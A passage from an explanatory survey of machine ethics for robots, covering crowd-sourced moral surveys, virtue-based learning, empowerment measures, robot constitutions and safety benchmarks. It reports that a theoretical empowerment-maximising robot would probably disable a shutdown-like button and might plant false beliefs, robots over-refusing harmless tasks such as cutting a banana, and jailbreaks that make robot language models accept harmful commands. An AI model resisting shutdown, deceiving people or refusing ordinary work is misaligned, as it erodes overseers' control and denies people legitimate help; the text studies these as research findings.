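Learning from many people raises the question of whose choices should count. In the Moral Machine, a survey created at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, members of the public choose whom a driverless car should harm when it cannot avoid harming someone, such as two passengers or five pedestrians. Researchers look for patterns in the answers that could guide a machine.

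Génova and colleagues object that this reduces ethics to imitating the majority. They point out that parents would be outraged if a school taught children to do whatever most people do. If most respondents are prejudiced against a group, the machine will learn the prejudice, and anyone who wants to correct it must already have some other standard of right and wrong. Choosing the respondents also requires such a standard, since researchers who leave out sadists have made an ethical judgement before the survey starts. The only justification for the resulting formula is that it agrees with the people who answered.

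One reply is that it might be safer to imitate millions of people than a few ethicists, whose rules may not be as universal as they seem. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University made this argument in 2005, when they proposed that household robots learn from statistics on what people across the web consider acceptable. Their idea anticipated language models trained on human text.

Hooker and Kim also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are better than other people's, though the research they cite is mostly about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. They add that the Andersons' method gives no answer where ethicists disagree. The Andersons accept this and reply, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), that people should stay involved in such decisions. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine sometimes has to act and that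 not choosing is also a choice, which is plainly true of a robot beside someone who has fallen.

Another reply is that majority opinion is good evidence on some questions. How close a robot may stand to a stranger, or whether it should knock before entering, depends largely on what people in that place expect. Génova and colleagues accept that the Moral Machine reflects social customs effectively. Their objection is much stronger on questions such as whose life matters more, where a majority can be wrong. Engineers could use surveys for customs and exclude questions about the worth of lives, but that exclusion would be a requirement that did not come from the survey.

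The Andersons' method is clearly easier to justify, because an engineer can trace each clause back to the cases it came from and ask whether the ethicists judged them well.

### Training virtues

Some researchers want robots to learn stable habits instead of principles or preferences. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) built a reasoning system inspired by virtue ethics and tried it on a simulated elder-care robot. Engineers can tune the robot's "character" to suit where it works, since ethical expectations can differ even within one region.

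In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that rules written in advance are brittle when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change, and that a robot can follow them without acquiring any lasting habit. They also object that a single reward combines safety, fairness and other values into one number. This hides the trade-offs between them, and the robot may learn to raise the number without doing what its designers wanted.

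Ghasemi and Crowley propose treating a virtue such as honesty as a disposition, a pattern in the robot's policy that persists when its incentives, partners or surroundings change. Researchers would test for it by changing these things and checking whether the robot still behaves honestly. The robot would learn partly by observing other agents, including imperfect ones, and would keep a separate score for each value. Ghasemi and Crowley also want researchers to draw on Confucian, Daoist and Persian ethics.

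Separate scores make trade-offs visible, such as when one policy is safer and another is fairer. Ghasemi and Crowley accept that the scores alone do not determine which policy to use.

One of the methods they recommend, affinity-based reinforcement learning, gives the robot a template of virtuous behaviour and penalises departures from it. The robot maximises

(expected reward) − λ × (average squared difference from the template)

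where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In earlier experiments with a simple role-playing game, the learned policy chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased, approaching the template's frequency.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the template has the robot tell the truth 90 per cent of the time, and that a lie earns a reward of 1 while the truth earns nothing. With λ = 5, the best policy is to tell the truth 80 per cent of the time. With λ = 50, it is 89 per cent. But if the reward for lying rises to 10 and the robot keeps learning with λ = 5, the best policy is to lie every time. The penalty produces an honest habit only while the reward for lying is small compared with λ, which is not what people usually mean by an honest character.

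Someone also has to write the template, which Ghasemi and Crowley expect to be difficult for complicated tasks. Their proposed design keeps some rules. A filter first removes any action that breaks a non-negotiable safety constraint, and another component then chooses between a policy based on virtues and one based on consequences. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

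They also ask whether any such method can avoid turning ethics back into a single reward. The affinity-based method does not, because the robot subtracts the penalty from the reward and maximises the result.

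## Could one general aim replace a list of rules?

Turning ethics into a single number may be less of a problem if the number measures something that matters in nearly every situation. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) propose one such number, empowerment, which measures how much an agent can affect the world it perceives. A robot would act to keep people's empowerment high, along with its own.

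Salge and Polani, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, argue that robots living among people will meet situations nobody planned for, and so need guidance general enough to give them new goals and help them choose between ways of doing the same job. Asimov's Laws are general, but they rely on words such as "harm", which no sensor measures. A robot could instead calculate empowerment from a model of how its actions change its later sensor readings, without interpreting ordinary language.

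### Counting what someone can bring about

Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what its sensors will later register:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the later state of its sensors, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. Its maximum over all choices of *p*(*a*) is the channel capacity, which engineers also use to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. The formula takes the maximum because it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it will actually do.

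Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that empowerment is high only when the agent can reach many different states, which makes the first term large, and each action has a predictable outcome, which makes the second term small.

In a perfectly predictable world the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. If the woman in the house can reach eight places, she has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. If the care robot parks in the hallway and blocks all but two of them, she has 1 bit, and if it shuts her in one room, she has 0 bits.

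Unreliable controls also reduce empowerment. A wheelchair that can take her to either of two rooms gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes to the wrong room one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits. If it goes to the wrong room half the time, she has none, although she still ends up in both rooms equally often.

The robot chooses actions as a consequence engine does, scoring each predicted state by its empowerment. Salge and Polani point out that an agent may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but won't jump because the fall would leave it with fewer options. If its movements are unreliable, it keeps further from the edge.

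### Three quantities for three Laws

Salge and Polani use three versions of the measure, each of which roughly parallels one of Asimov's Laws.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Law | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Human's | Human's | First | Protects the person and keeps out of her way |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human's | Robot's | Second | Stays within her influence and responds reliably |
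| Robot empowerment | Robot's | Robot's | Third | Avoids damage and getting stuck |

They calculated these quantities for simple simulated scenes. In one, a laser barrier stopped a person but did not affect the robot. Human empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, which let the person past, and low when it stood right beside her and blocked her movement. Without any rule about lasers, the robot had a reason to block the beam, but only while she was close enough to cross.

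In another scene, the robot shut down whenever it came too close to the person. Its own empowerment fell to zero there, so maximising that quantity would keep it away from her. But the shutdown also gave her a way to control the robot's position, so transfer empowerment was slightly higher in a ring around her, and the two quantities conflicted there.

Experiments with a computer game tested how a companion character behaves when it combines these aims. In one case, enemies threatened both the companion and the player. The companion escaped first, then killed the enemy attacking the player, then killed the other enemy. This breaks Asimov's ranking, but the player had health to spare and was better off with a living companion.

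The companion also behaved in ways the researchers did not want. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge recalled that it was at first "very afraid" of the player. Its model treated the player's actions as random, which meant the player might shoot it at any moment. The researchers added the assumption that the player would not destroy the companion's empowerment. The companion also sometimes shot the player. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine without losing any abilities, so the injury did not change the score within the two or three steps the companion looked ahead. The researchers then made lost health reduce the player's abilities. Both changes were sensible, but the researchers needed their own judgement of good behaviour to see that anything was wrong.

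Someone also has to decide how to combine the three quantities. A strict ranking would not work well, because some action nearly always raises human empowerment slightly, so the robot would never consider the other two. A weighted sum needs weights, which again seem arbitrary. Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead, because a robot that is broken or unresponsive cannot help anyone later. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) similarly suggests that a robot that aims at people's well-being might learn to obey and to protect itself because both serve that aim. This proposal is far from working beyond toy examples.

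### A fall without a rule about falls

Empowerment would help with the gap in ALMI's rules. A woman lying on the kitchen floor with a broken hip can't reach anywhere else, so she has almost no empowerment in the position-based example. Fetching help could restore it, so the robot has a reason to act even if nobody thought of falls. If she is only exercising, her empowerment is still high because she can get up. But the robot's model has to include whether she can get up, which its camera may not reveal.

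Suppose she is hurt and tells the robot not to call anyone. If it reliably obeys such instructions, she controls whether the call happens, which is worth 1 bit. If it calls anyway, she loses that bit now but may regain several when she can walk again. Looking a few minutes ahead favours obeying her, while looking a few months ahead may favour calling. The seemingly technical choice of time horizon therefore decides between her autonomy and her safety. Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation, and note that laws often restrict people's freedom now to prevent damage later.

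The result also depends on which sensors the model includes. If the model registers only the woman's position, the robot will protect her ability to move around but may carry off her telephone. Adding sensors creates a different problem, because empowerment counts outcomes without weighing their importance. A working remote control for a television with 200 channels gives her 7.6 bits, more than twice as many as being able to reach eight places. A robot that could repair either the remote or her wheelchair might therefore choose the remote.

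People may also want fewer options. The woman who asks the robot at breakfast to lock the biscuits away is asking for less empowerment that evening. Measuring her empowerment over a long horizon might justify locking them up for the sake of her health, but not if she simply dislikes being tempted. A robot can also wrong someone without taking away any options. If the medication robot reveals a patient's HIV status to his visitors, his empowerment may be unchanged.

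The measure also does not distinguish good uses of an ability from bad ones. A knife increases the empowerment of both a cook and a violent intruder, so the robot has a reason to give it to either unless its model also includes the possible victims.

Another weakness of transfer empowerment, which Salge and Polani note, is that it rewards consistent responses even when they match the person's actions badly. A robot that always turns left when told "right", and right when told "left", scores the same 1 bit as an obedient one. The person could learn to give the opposite order, but people don't usually call that obedience.

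Salge and Polani treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to whatever job the robot has, and they do not claim that their measures give "a complete and sufficient account" of ethical robot behaviour. This more modest claim is easier to defend, since empowerment could give a robot with an ordinary task a reason not to block a doorway.

### Penalties for side effects

Another general approach is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward when its actions change too much. The penalty compares the results of its actions with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. One version, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states of the world harder to reach. Another, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the robot's own ability to achieve other goals. The robot can be penalised for breaking a vase without any rule about vases,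 because the vase can't be made whole again.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that these penalties measure what the robot's actions rule out from the robot's perspective, not what people can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) add in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a state can remain reachable even if a person can no longer influence whether it is reached. Suppose a robot carries the woman to every room in turn on its own schedule. All eight rooms remain reachable, but her actions don't affect where she goes, so her empowerment over her location is zero.

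But like Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb conditions, a penalty measured against doing nothing gives the robot no reason to help someone who has already fallen.

### Trying it on assistants

Salge told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that the team was not yet using the method on real robots, mainly because channel capacity is hard to calculate far ahead in a rich environment. Researchers have since relied on approximations. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), an assistant that Du and colleagues built in 2020 used the diversity of final states a person could reach instead of channel capacity. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that simulated robots learned to move among people in a socially acceptable way when human empowerment was used as a reward.

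Some approximations also change the robot's aim. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the maximum in the original formula, from effective empowerment, the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. A woman who could go to eight rooms but always sits in the kitchen has 3 bits of potential empowerment but no effective empowerment. A robot that maximised effective empowerment could have a reason to disturb her routine.

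The best evidence from human users concerns software. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In their method, a language model estimates how probable each continuation is in text that people have written. The method selects the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to write only that much.

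In one study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, the success rate on hard problems was on average about 2.9 times as high as with an assistant trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

These are good results for a method that needs no ratings from users and does not try to infer their goals. But the study was small, and it tested whether the assistant was useful, not whether it was ethical. The method also uses how predictable a piece of code is as a proxy for how little it matters. A line that deletes an old file may be as predictable as a closing bracket, but the programmer may want to decide whether to include it.

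### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues tested how an assistant affects someone it does not serve. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. For comparison, other assistants learned to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if she had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

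| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment aim | Bystander disempowered, inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each row covers 100 random layouts. The empowerment aim did less damage than goal inference, though the difference is clear only in the last two rows, and it still disempowered the bystander in more than a quarter of the layouts. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal itself. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her never helped the user.

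An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. The researchers tried this on 106 layouts where the original aim had disempowered the bystander. The change increased her empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They gave both people equal weight, but acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

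### Changing the measure

Heitzig and Potham try to repair these faults by redefining what a robot should maximise. In place of channel capacity, they measure how many goals a person could attain, allowing for her mistakes. If *C* is her chance of attaining a given goal, discounted for delay, her power in bits is

power = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

where the sum covers all her possible goals, and ζ, which is greater than 1, sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success. They suggest ζ = 2.

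Suppose the robot offers the woman a menu, and she is eight times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other item. If we ignore delay, the two measures compare as follows:

| Items on the menu | Chance she gets what she wants | Channel capacity | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 1.0 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 7 | 57% | 2.8 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 20 | 30% | 4.3 bits | 0.8 bits |

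Channel capacity always favours a longer menu, while the new measure is highest at seven items. This is an improvement, but with seven items she would still get the wrong one 43 per cent of the time. With ζ = 4, the best menu has two items, so someone has to decide how much reliability matters compared with choice.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that a robot using their measure would sometimes ask for confirmation. In their example, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and the robot asks her to confirm once before it obeys.

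When several people are involved, they combine the scores, giving extra weight to people with the least power. At one setting, no gain for three people with 1 bit each would justify reducing a fourth person's power from 1 bit to zero. They expect this weighting to make the robot less likely to give anyone the means to harm others, but they don't formally analyze that case.

The work is theoretical, and some of its predictions are uncomfortable. The robot would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when doing so increased people's total power as the measure defines it. They suggest adding a penalty to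 discourage the lies, which would give the robot a second aim besides empowerment.

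## Do robots guided by language models still need a specification?

Salge and Polani chose empowerment partly because a robot can calculate it without interpreting ordinary language. Many newer robots run on models that handle ordinary language well. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall that roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build Asimov's Laws into robots because the Laws were in English. Engineers can now give a model such laws as plain text, with a camera image, and ask whether an action would break them. This could spare engineers much of the work of writing a formal specification, if the model applies the text roughly as people would.

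### From an instruction to a movement

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can describe a photograph of a kitchen or answer questions about it. A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs motor commands.

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, uses the last two kinds together. The company's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes the planner, a vision-language model that accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, a Dutch news report, gives the example of a humanoid robot that has to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. In outline, such a system works like this:

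1. The planner receives the instruction and the camera images, and writes a series of steps, such as "pick up the watering can".
2. The movement model receives one step and the latest images, and outputs commands for the motors.
3. The movement changes what the cameras record, and the movement model adjusts its commands.
4. The planner judges from the images whether the step has worked. It then moves to the next step or changes the plan.

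A robot guided by a language model still senses, thinks and acts in a loop, but no programmer has written a rule that connects a particular image with a particular command.

The planner can often judge cases that no rule covers, because its training text describes far more of ordinary life than any group of stakeholders could list. Suppose ALMI had only its rules about meals and smoke. If asked whether the robot should keep cooking while the woman lies on the floor, a language model would very probably answer that it should check on her first, because in many stories, manuals and conversations a person on the floor may need help. It might also advise against a spoken reminder about HIV medicine in front of visitors. This is compatible with McDowell's argument against written principles, because a network can reach a sensible verdict without containing a principle that anyone could state.

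The robots are much less versatile with their hands. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, Google had trained the model specifically for each task in its demonstration video.

### Semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues define semantic safety as following common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and mean. For example, a robot should cut up blueberries before it gives them to a one-year-old, and it should keep blankets off space heaters. A program that only tracks shapes and contact may register little difference between a blanket on a heater and a blanket on a chair. To recognise the danger, it also needs information that heaters are meant to get hot.

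Such constraints usually depend more on context than physical safety constraints do. Turning off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance and dangerous at most other times. The harm also tends to come later. A blanket may take a while to catch fire, whereas a collision hurts someone at once. Sinha and colleagues regard physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum.

They think nobody can list all the semantic constraints, because there are too many rare ones. With 1,000 kinds of household object, there are 999,000 ways to put one kind on top of another, without considering who is in the room or whether the heater is plugged in. Even describing the situations mathematically is extremely difficult, because different rules depend on different facts. The braking rule needed only a distance and a speed, but a rule about blueberries needs the size of the fruit, the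 age of the child and the fact that small children put things in their mouths.

### The first robot constitution

A robot constitution is a list of principles in ordinary language that engineers give to a robot's model, either to follow or to check actions against. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea for a system that collects training data. The system chose many of its tasks itself, so it needed a way to avoid bad ones. Over seven months, 53 robots attempted tasks about 77,000 times in four office buildings, usually with one person supervising three to five robots.

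Its constitution has safety rules, embodiment rules, and foundational rules adapted from Asimov's Laws. The safety rules discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. The embodiment rules describe the robot's limits, such as having only one arm. A user can add a command for the robot to follow.

A vision-language model describes the scene and names five objects in it. A language model uses this description and the constitution to propose tasks. In a separate step, a language model checks each proposal against the constitution and either assigns it a method, such as remote control by a person, or rejects it with a reason. The robot attempts one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random.

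Ahn and colleagues tested the constitution in five scenes that contained things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They compared it with a minimal prompt with no rules.

| Where the constitution was used | Tasks accepted | Safe and feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 34 | 5 (15%) |
| Filtering only | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Proposing only | 39 | 26 (67%) |
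| Proposing and filtering | 30 | 25 (83%) |

The constitution clearly helped, although one accepted task in six was still unsuitable. In a sample of 64 scenes from the robots' surroundings, the system proposed 259 tasks, of which 31 were unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable ones. The 14 it missed were all meant for remote control, and the human operators refused them.

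Ahn and colleagues conclude that prompting a model does not guarantee it will follow the prompt, so people still have to supervise the robots. They also gave the robots conventional safety controls. The language model works from a description written by another model, and if that description omits a child beside the table, a rule about children cannot help.

### Rules from photographs and hospital records

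Ahn and colleagues wrote their constitution by hand, so it covers only what they thought of. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had models generate the rules:

1. They took a photograph from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
2. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
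3. The vision-language model wrote several contexts for the new picture and, for each context, instructions with good, neutral and bad results.
4. It also wrote rules that would prevent the bad results.

For a picture of a chainsaw on a table, one rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. The robot's context matters because it is reasonable to tell a demolition robot to saw through a table leg, but not a robot butler clearing away dinner.

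A program then assembled the rules into a constitution, going through the list and adding a rule only if no earlier rule covered it and it caused no ethical conflict. Finally, a language model amended the rules by repeatedly inventing a situation in which a rule would give a bad result and rewriting the rule to deal with it. For example, Asimov's First Law, taken literally, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version lets it minimise harm instead.

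The amending process resembles what happened when the Andersons' ethicist entered a case that contradicted the learned principle, but here a model supplies both the case and the verdict. Using a model is much faster and can find gaps that stakeholders would miss. However, if the model doesn't flag a bad result, the rule stays unchanged.

To test the constitutions, the researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV. Some questions use the edited photographs. Others draw on US emergency departments' injury reports for 2023, which cover 338,265 cases, and the rest pose dilemmas, many of them from science fiction. A typical question gives a context and an instruction, such as to leave a school corridor without warning signs after mopping it, and asks whether the instruction is undesirable. The validation set contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. A model's score is the percentage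 of its verdicts that match the human labels.

### How much does a constitution add?

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. They ran each test twice, once normally and once with an instruction to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution. The second run simulates a model that somebody has corrupted.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
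|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| What a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from photographs, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline result is the 84.3 per cent in the last row, compared with 58.6 per cent without a constitution. Most of that difference comes from the reversed runs. In the normal runs, the same constitution raised the score by only about four percentage points. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the researchers asked a model without a constitution whether the instruction was undesirable, and a model with one whether the instruction violated it. Part of the lead will also be due to luck, because this constitution was the best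 of 339.

A constitution consisting only of the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in normal runs. Sermanet and colleagues accept that such results may reflect the model more than the constitution. The model already had most of the judgement, and the rules adjusted it slightly. On the injury questions, Asimov's Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent but raised that of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent.

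The reversed runs give a better reason to write detailed rules. "Do not exit the fenced area" is harder for a model with corrupted values to misapply than "do what a good person would do", because it doesn't depend on what is good. The fence rule is also close to an ordinary specification. But detailed rules can make a constitution too long. The longest one in the table has roughly 50,000 words, which is too much for most people to review and slows the model down.

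In a live demonstration, the model mistakenly objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also refused to let anyone cut an egg, classing it as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't consider the egg refusal a plain error, since people disagree about using animals for food. Another generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision. The researchers would let people delete this rule in most places, but suggest that a healthcare facility might want to keep it.

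A constitution also doesn't settle what to do about the woman on the kitchen floor who doesn't want anyone told. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to seek assistance if a situation becomes unsafe, to respect people's privacy, and to get consent before it acts. Its first rule gives priority to her "safety and well-being", but she may think her well-being includes being left alone. The model will produce an answer, and the robot may act on it, though nobody has decided how to balance these rules. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting such conflicts to future work.

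### Newer tests from Google

A model could fairly easily do well on the first ASIMOV benchmark without looking at the pictures. In many of the questions with generated pictures, the wording alone showed whether the instruction was bad. Sermanet and colleagues therefore added a smaller set of questions that a model can answer only by looking at the picture, such as whether to put a finger under the object shown.

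Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which also tests models on video and on the physical limits of a particular robot. They found a gap between models' performance on text and on other kinds of input, and wrote that models will have to close such gaps before they can meet industrial safety standards, which set how reliable a safety function must be. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every leading model in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated at least 30 per cent of the constraints when it had to combine images, physics and the robot's limits. Those models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

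Google DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2. Dutchcowboys reports that it measures whether the planner can refuse unsafe actions by the movement model and whether the robot asks for human help when it is uncertain. IT Brief UK reports that Google DeepMind called the new planner its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. In November 2026 the company released a further version, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. These are the developer's claims about its own products, based partly on its own benchmarks, so outside tests matter.

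### What independent tests measure

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) tested language models on decisions a robot might have to make around people. These included how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show, and how to act in rescues and home assistance. They tested whether the models discriminated directly and, separately, whether they would accept dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions. They concluded that robots run by such models risk doing both, and that systematic, routine risk assessments are urgently needed.

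Discrimination is hard to detect with a benchmark like ASIMOV, which evaluates one instruction at a time. Standing two metres away from somebody is harmless in itself, but a robot that does this only with disabled people treats them worse than others. Detecting this requires comparing the robot's behaviour towards different people, so a guardrail that checks each action separately would miss it too.

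*IS-Bench* (2025) tests planners in simulated households, where a robot's own actions can create new dangers as it works. It evaluates how the robot handles risks during a task as well as whether it finishes the task. Even the best models tested often failed to reduce risks, mostly because they did not recognise them. Prompting a model to reason about safety made it safer, but it then completed fewer tasks. The simulation changes only when the robot acts, so a real kitchen, where a person could come in and touch a hot stove, is probably harder.

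*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to turn broad principles into test results. It starts from the five principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It divides these into 43 attributes and 121 behaviours, and finally into 135 observables, which a program can check in the records of a simulation. An observable might require a drone to detect a vehicle in at least half the camera frames in which the vehicle appears.

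Diller and colleagues applied this to a simulated drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar and reports them. They tested it in 215 configurations across 12 levels of difficulty. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, so it would have scored well on a test of mission completion alone. But it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in the easy configurations, and they conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

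Their score for each run is the difficulty of the easiest observable that the drone passed, and a separate confidence value gives the share of observables passed. A worse run can therefore score higher, so the two values need to be read together. In their example, three observables have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. If it fails only the easiest, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67 per cent.

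Even if engineers let a language model decide what a robot does, somebody still has to specify what counts as passing before anyone can test the robot. In ASIMOV, people's labels for individual cases define this, and in REBAR, the 135 observables do. Diller and colleagues report that writing the observables is highly labour-intensive and takes expertise in both robotics and the field of use.

### Constraints for one room

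Engineers can also have a language model write the specification. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a system called RoboGuard that combines a model's judgement with the formal methods engineers use for hand-written rules. It works in roughly this way:

1. Engineers write a few general safety rules in ordinary language.
2. A trusted language model, separate from the robot's planner, applies these rules to the current scene and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a common form of temporal logic.
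3. A program checks the planner's proposed actions against the constraints, using methods that can construct a sequence of actions that satisfies them.

The constraints refer only to actions that the robot can take in its present surroundings. Suppose the general rule is not to give anyone food that could choke them, and the scene contains a one-year-old and a bowl of blueberries. The model might write:

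`not hand_over_blueberries until cut_blueberries`

If the planner proposes to pick up the bowl, go to the child and hand it over, the program can detect the violation because the plan has no cutting step before the handover. This works even if nobody thought of blueberries in advance.

Small details of the logic still matter. In linear temporal logic, "A until B" normally requires B to happen at some point. Read this way, the constraint makes the robot cut the blueberries even if the child wants a banana. The model should use the weaker form of "until", which also allows the robot to neither cut nor hand over the blueberries.

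This combination uses each part for what it does well. A program can easily check a short plan against a few constraints, and the constraints are short enough for a person to read. They are also in logic, so engineers could in principle run the same conflict check that found faults in hand-written rule sets. But the program guarantees only that the plan meets the constraints it receives. If the model doesn't identify the blueberries as a choking hazard, it writes no constraint, the plan passes the check, and the robot hands over the bowl. In the formula K, S ⊢ R, an unverified model has written S, so the value of the proof depends on whether the model got S right.

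A separate checker also helps against people who try to misuse a robot. Researchers have repeatedly shown that carefully worded instructions can get a robot's language model to accept harmful commands. Sermanet and colleagues assumed that such an attack on a self-driving car had succeeded, and asked a second model to judge the resulting command from the camera images. The second model caught the bad command in all seven test situations when given certain constitutions, and in five with no constitution or special prompting. Seven situations are too few to show how often such a check would fail, and the test assumed that nobody had attacked the second model.

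### Right in words, wrong in movement

Most of these tests examine a model's words, but the people in the house are affected by what the robot does. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but crushes the chips in its grip. They also warn that a robot's actions may contradict its sensible-sounding reasoning, or that it may do the right thing for the wrong reason. Such a robot is difficult to supervise because people cannot reliably predict its actions from its explanations.

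A robot's movements can fail to match its written plan because one model produces the plan and another controls the movement, using learned links between images, words and motor commands that nobody has verified. The planner may output "hand her the tea gently", but the movement model determines how hard the robot grips. Even when one model produces both the words and the movement, training it to give good explanations does not ensure that its movements match them.

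Conversely, an instruction can sound harmless but be dangerous to carry out. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng and colleagues point out that checking text does not verify whether an action respects the robot's physical limits or its surroundings. Almost any constitution would allow "Wipe the table", but the robot's arm may sweep a lit candle onto the carpet while doing it.

Present movement models also fail quite often. Dutchcowboys reports that Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 89.6 per cent of attempts at precise insertion tasks with ordinary grippers. With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but screwed one in only 36 per cent of the time. Even if a planner judged correctly that an old woman needed a new bulb, the robot would usually fail to screw it in. Robots are limited by their sensors too. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot that cannot smell will not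 detect spoiled milk before serving it.

For these reasons, a language model cannot replace the specifications that engineers already know how to write and verify. Verified limits on speed and force still protect people when the planner's instructions are wrong or the movement model fails to follow them. But the planner still decides whether the care robot should lift the woman from the floor when she has asked it to leave her alone.

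## Should robots make ethical decisions at all?

If a woman lying on the kitchen floor asks a robot to leave her alone, the robot must either obey her or get help. Critics of machine ethics think engineers should not put a robot in that position. Some argue that robots lack the understanding such choices require, and others argue that people must remain answerable for the results. Most of them think engineers should build safe robots, limit where the robots work, and leave ethical decisions to people.

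### Moral competence

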